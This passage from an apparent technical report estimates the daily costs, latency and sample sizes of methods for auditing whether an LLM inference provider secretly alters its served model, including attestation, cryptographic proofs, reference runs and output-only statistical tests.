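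Solberg cites a public on-demand price of $2.50 an hour for that GPU in October 2026, which puts the cost of serving at $1,292 a day. The H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Reported prices vary by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October H100 transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an estimate that the rental price of an RTX PRO 6000 had risen about 65% since January. A price change affects serving and proving equally, so the ratios between their costs stay accurate longer than the dollar figures.

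### One day's bill

| Method | Work per day | Cost per day | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, with no audit | 517 GPU-hours | $1,292 | Provider |
| Attesting every reply | 1–3% of throughput | $13–40 | Provider |
| Proving every reply | 25,700 GPU-hours | $64,000 | Provider |
| Proving 3,000 replies | 77 GPU-hours | $192 | Provider |
| Reference run | 313 requests and one GPU-hour | about $4 | Auditor |
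| Output-only test | 200 requests and one GPU-hour | about $3 | Auditor |

The proof rows use Solberg's 6.4 cents per request. Proving every reply would keep about 1,070 GPUs busy, compared with 22 for serving.

The reference run assumes 5,000 generated tokens, the upper end of the range *DiFR* reports for detecting an FP8 cache in its two 8-billion-parameter models. At 16 tokens per reply, that is 313 requests. Checking the replies takes less than four minutes on a GPU, but the auditor will probably have to rent one for at least an hour. The output-only row uses API-TAIL's 200 requests. Both rows assume the provider charges $1 per million tokens.

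### Where the figures do not match

The 3,000 replies and the 6.4 cents come from different systems. Guo and colleagues need about 3,000 audits because their test may detect only 1% of the altered replies it checks. A Sable proof is exact, so an altered reply has no valid proof unless it happens to match the integer model's reply. If the provider alters 10% of its replies, the auditor needs only 29 proofs (ln(0.05)/ln(0.9), rounded up) for a 95% chance of checking at least one altered reply, at a cost of about $2.

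Guo and colleagues ran their checks by repeating inference on an Intel processor, not with Sable proofs. Each rerun takes about 400 times as long as ordinary inference, so 3,000 reruns for this service would take 620 machine-hours, or 26 machines running all day. Logging would cost the provider about $4 a day in lost throughput.

The $192 also leaves out the cost of switching to the integer model. Based on Solberg's timings, an ordinary 8-bit engine would handle each request in about 1.06 seconds, compared with 1.86 for the integer engine. Switching from an 8-bit engine would therefore add about $556 per day to a provider's serving costs, nearly three times the cost of the 3,000 proofs. Switching from the 16-bit model, served one request at a time, would add about $300 per day. With 32 requests at once and 512-token replies, however, the integer engine was slightly faster than the 16-bit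 one, which lacked the memory to run the whole batch together.

The estimate of $13 to $40 a day for attestation assumes patched serving software and a 1 to 3% performance loss on the RTX PRO 6000. Asad and Grunseid measured that loss on B200 GPUs, which rent for $9.52 an hour. At the 34 to 39% loss they measured on unpatched software, attestation would cost about $670 to $830 a day, which is more than 3,000 proofs would cost.

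FlashProve takes 223 seconds on an H100 for a batch of 24 requests, or about 0.8 cents per request at $2.95 an hour. That figure is far lower than Sable's, but it is for requests of only 1,024 tokens, and each proof checks one token by default.

### Who pays

The provider does the extra work for attestation and proofs and can pass the cost on to its customers. A request costs 0.13 cents to serve. Proving every reply adds 6.4 cents per request, while proving 3,000 replies out of a million adds about 0.02 cents per request when spread over all of them.

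If auditors can demand proofs for free, a competitor could run up the provider's costs. At $1 per million tokens, a request costs the customer about 0.4 cents, while proving it costs the provider 16 times as much. The provider would need to limit the number of proofs or charge for them, though a charge would discourage customers from auditing as well as discouraging abuse.

With reference runs and output-only tests, the auditor pays and the provider earns a little from the extra requests. The cost is low for one auditor, but 1,000 customers each spending $4 a day on the same test would together spend $4,000 a day. A shared auditor could run the test once and publish the result, as long as the provider treated that auditor like its other customers.

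Each method also has fixed costs, which matter most to small providers:

- **Attestation** requires suitable hardware and a review of every software release. If a review took ten hours at $100 an hour, weekly reviews would cost $143 a day, several times the lost throughput. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use, and confidential mode reserves only 700 megabytes of GPU memory.
- **Sable** needs about 24 minutes to compile its software on each new machine, which costs about $1. The larger expense is probably the engineering needed to serve the integer model.
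- **Reference runs** need a set of honest results to calibrate the threshold. *DiFR* used about a million tokens per configuration, which would take roughly an hour to generate with this model. The paper suggests a shortcut, which is to run one trusted copy with an FP8 cache and treat the resulting variation as acceptable. An auditor who did that could no longer detect an undisclosed FP8 cache.

The auditor may pay more per GPU-hour than the provider does, because auditors who need a GPU for only an hour usually can't use a yearly contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026 and reported that on-demand capacity was sold out.

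### How long the customer has to wait

Attestation gives the fastest answer, because the customer's software checks the machine before it sends the prompt.

With Sable, the customer waits almost two minutes, plus the time to download a 141-megabyte file, to confirm a reply that took less than two seconds. Proving four requests together cuts the cost from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per request, or from $64,000 to $44,000 a day, but raises the proving time to more than four minutes. A batch of eight did not fit in the GPU's memory.

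The amount of data would also be a burden. A million proofs a day would total about 141 terabytes, and 3,000 about 424 gigabytes. One *TopLoc* fingerprint for each of the million short replies would total about 258 megabytes.

How long a sampled audit takes to reach a conclusion about the service depends on how quickly samples accumulate. One GPU can generate 29 Sable proofs in 45 minutes, during which a provider that alters one reply in ten would send out about 3,100 altered replies. With IMMACULATE's 3,000 checks a day and a count that restarts each morning, reaching 95% confidence takes about a week, and the same provider would send out 700,000 altered replies in that time.

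Reference runs and output-only tests take minutes once the auditor has set the threshold. Their results apply to the period in which the auditor collected the replies, so the auditor has to repeat the run or test to detect later changes.

### If the provider alters fewer replies

Unlike the cost of attesting or proving every reply, the cost of a sampled audit depends on how often the provider cheats. The table shows how many samples the auditor needs for a 95% chance of catching the provider with exact proofs or IMMACULATE. The IMMACULATE column assumes one flag is enough to reject the provider. The last column assumes the MMD test needs 250 requests to detect complete substitution, and includes only API charges.

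| Share of replies altered | Exact proofs | IMMACULATE checks | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 ($2) | 3,000 | 25,000 requests ($102) |
| 1% | 299 ($19) | 30,000 | 2.5 million requests ($10,240) |
| 0.1% | 2,995 ($192) | 300,000 | 250 million requests ($1 million) |

For a provider that already serves the integer model, sampled proofs cost less than attestation when the share is above about 1.5%, and more when it is below about 0.5%. Between those values, which method is cheaper depends on how much attestation reduces throughput. At a share of 0.1%, the MMD test would cost more than proving every reply and would need 250 times the service's normal traffic.

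Reference runs also lose their price advantage if the replies are short. Token-DiFR needs about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights, so the auditor has to pool many 16-token replies, and the genuine ones dilute the evidence. If the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the share of altered replies, detecting a 1% share would take about 190,000 requests and cost roughly $860. Activation fingerprints would avoid most of this cost because they can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. Long replies would avoid it too, since the auditor could judge each one separately. With either approach, the threshold for judging single replies has to allow for false alarms, since a 1% false-positive rate would flag about three of 299 honest replies.

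If the provider lacks a shared seed, the auditor can measure how improbable the replies are under the reference model, but *DiFR* estimates that detecting faults such as quantization this way takes 5 to 10 times as many samples.

### Larger models and smaller services

A dense model the size of Llama-3.1-405B has about 12.5 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B. If serving and proving costs both grew in proportion, serving would cost about $16,000 a day and each proof about 80 cents. The 3,000 proofs would then cost $2,400, the same share of the serving cost as for the smaller model. Solberg has not tested a model this large, and memory could be an obstacle.

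Attestation could become relatively more expensive because the model has to run on several GPUs. This service also has long prompts and short replies, the pattern for which encrypting traffic between GPUs adds the most overhead. At a 3% loss, attestation would cost about $500 a day. At the 14.4% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured with eight GPUs and 256-token replies, it would cost $2,700, slightly more than the 3,000 proofs. A reference run at 16 bits would need at least five B200s, raising the auditor's hourly rental from $2.50 to about $48.

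Proofs can cost more relative to serving when the model is a mixture of experts. Sable takes almost as long to prove a request to Qwen3-30B-A3B as one to the dense model, although Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth as many parameters per token. If an efficient engine could serve it for a tenth of the dense model's cost, serving would cost $129 a day and 3,000 proofs would cost $176.

The size of the service matters just as much for sampled proofs. If a proof takes about 45 times as long as serving the request, 3,000 proofs add 3,000 × 45 / 1,000,000, or 13.5%, to the computation of a service that handles one million requests a day. They add only about 0.01% at one billion requests a day, but at 10,000 they would take 13.5 times as much computation as the service itself. A provider that small could instead run 29 exact proofs, which would add about 13%, if it needed to rule out only substitution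 of 10% or more.

If the total number of tokens stays the same, longer replies take much more time to generate but hardly any more to prove, so proving takes less time relative to serving. Based on Solberg's batch measurements, a request with 2,048 tokens in the prompt and 2,048 in the reply would take about 5.4 seconds of GPU time to serve. The proof would take about 17 times as long, so proving 3,000 out of one million daily requests would add about 5% to the total serving time.
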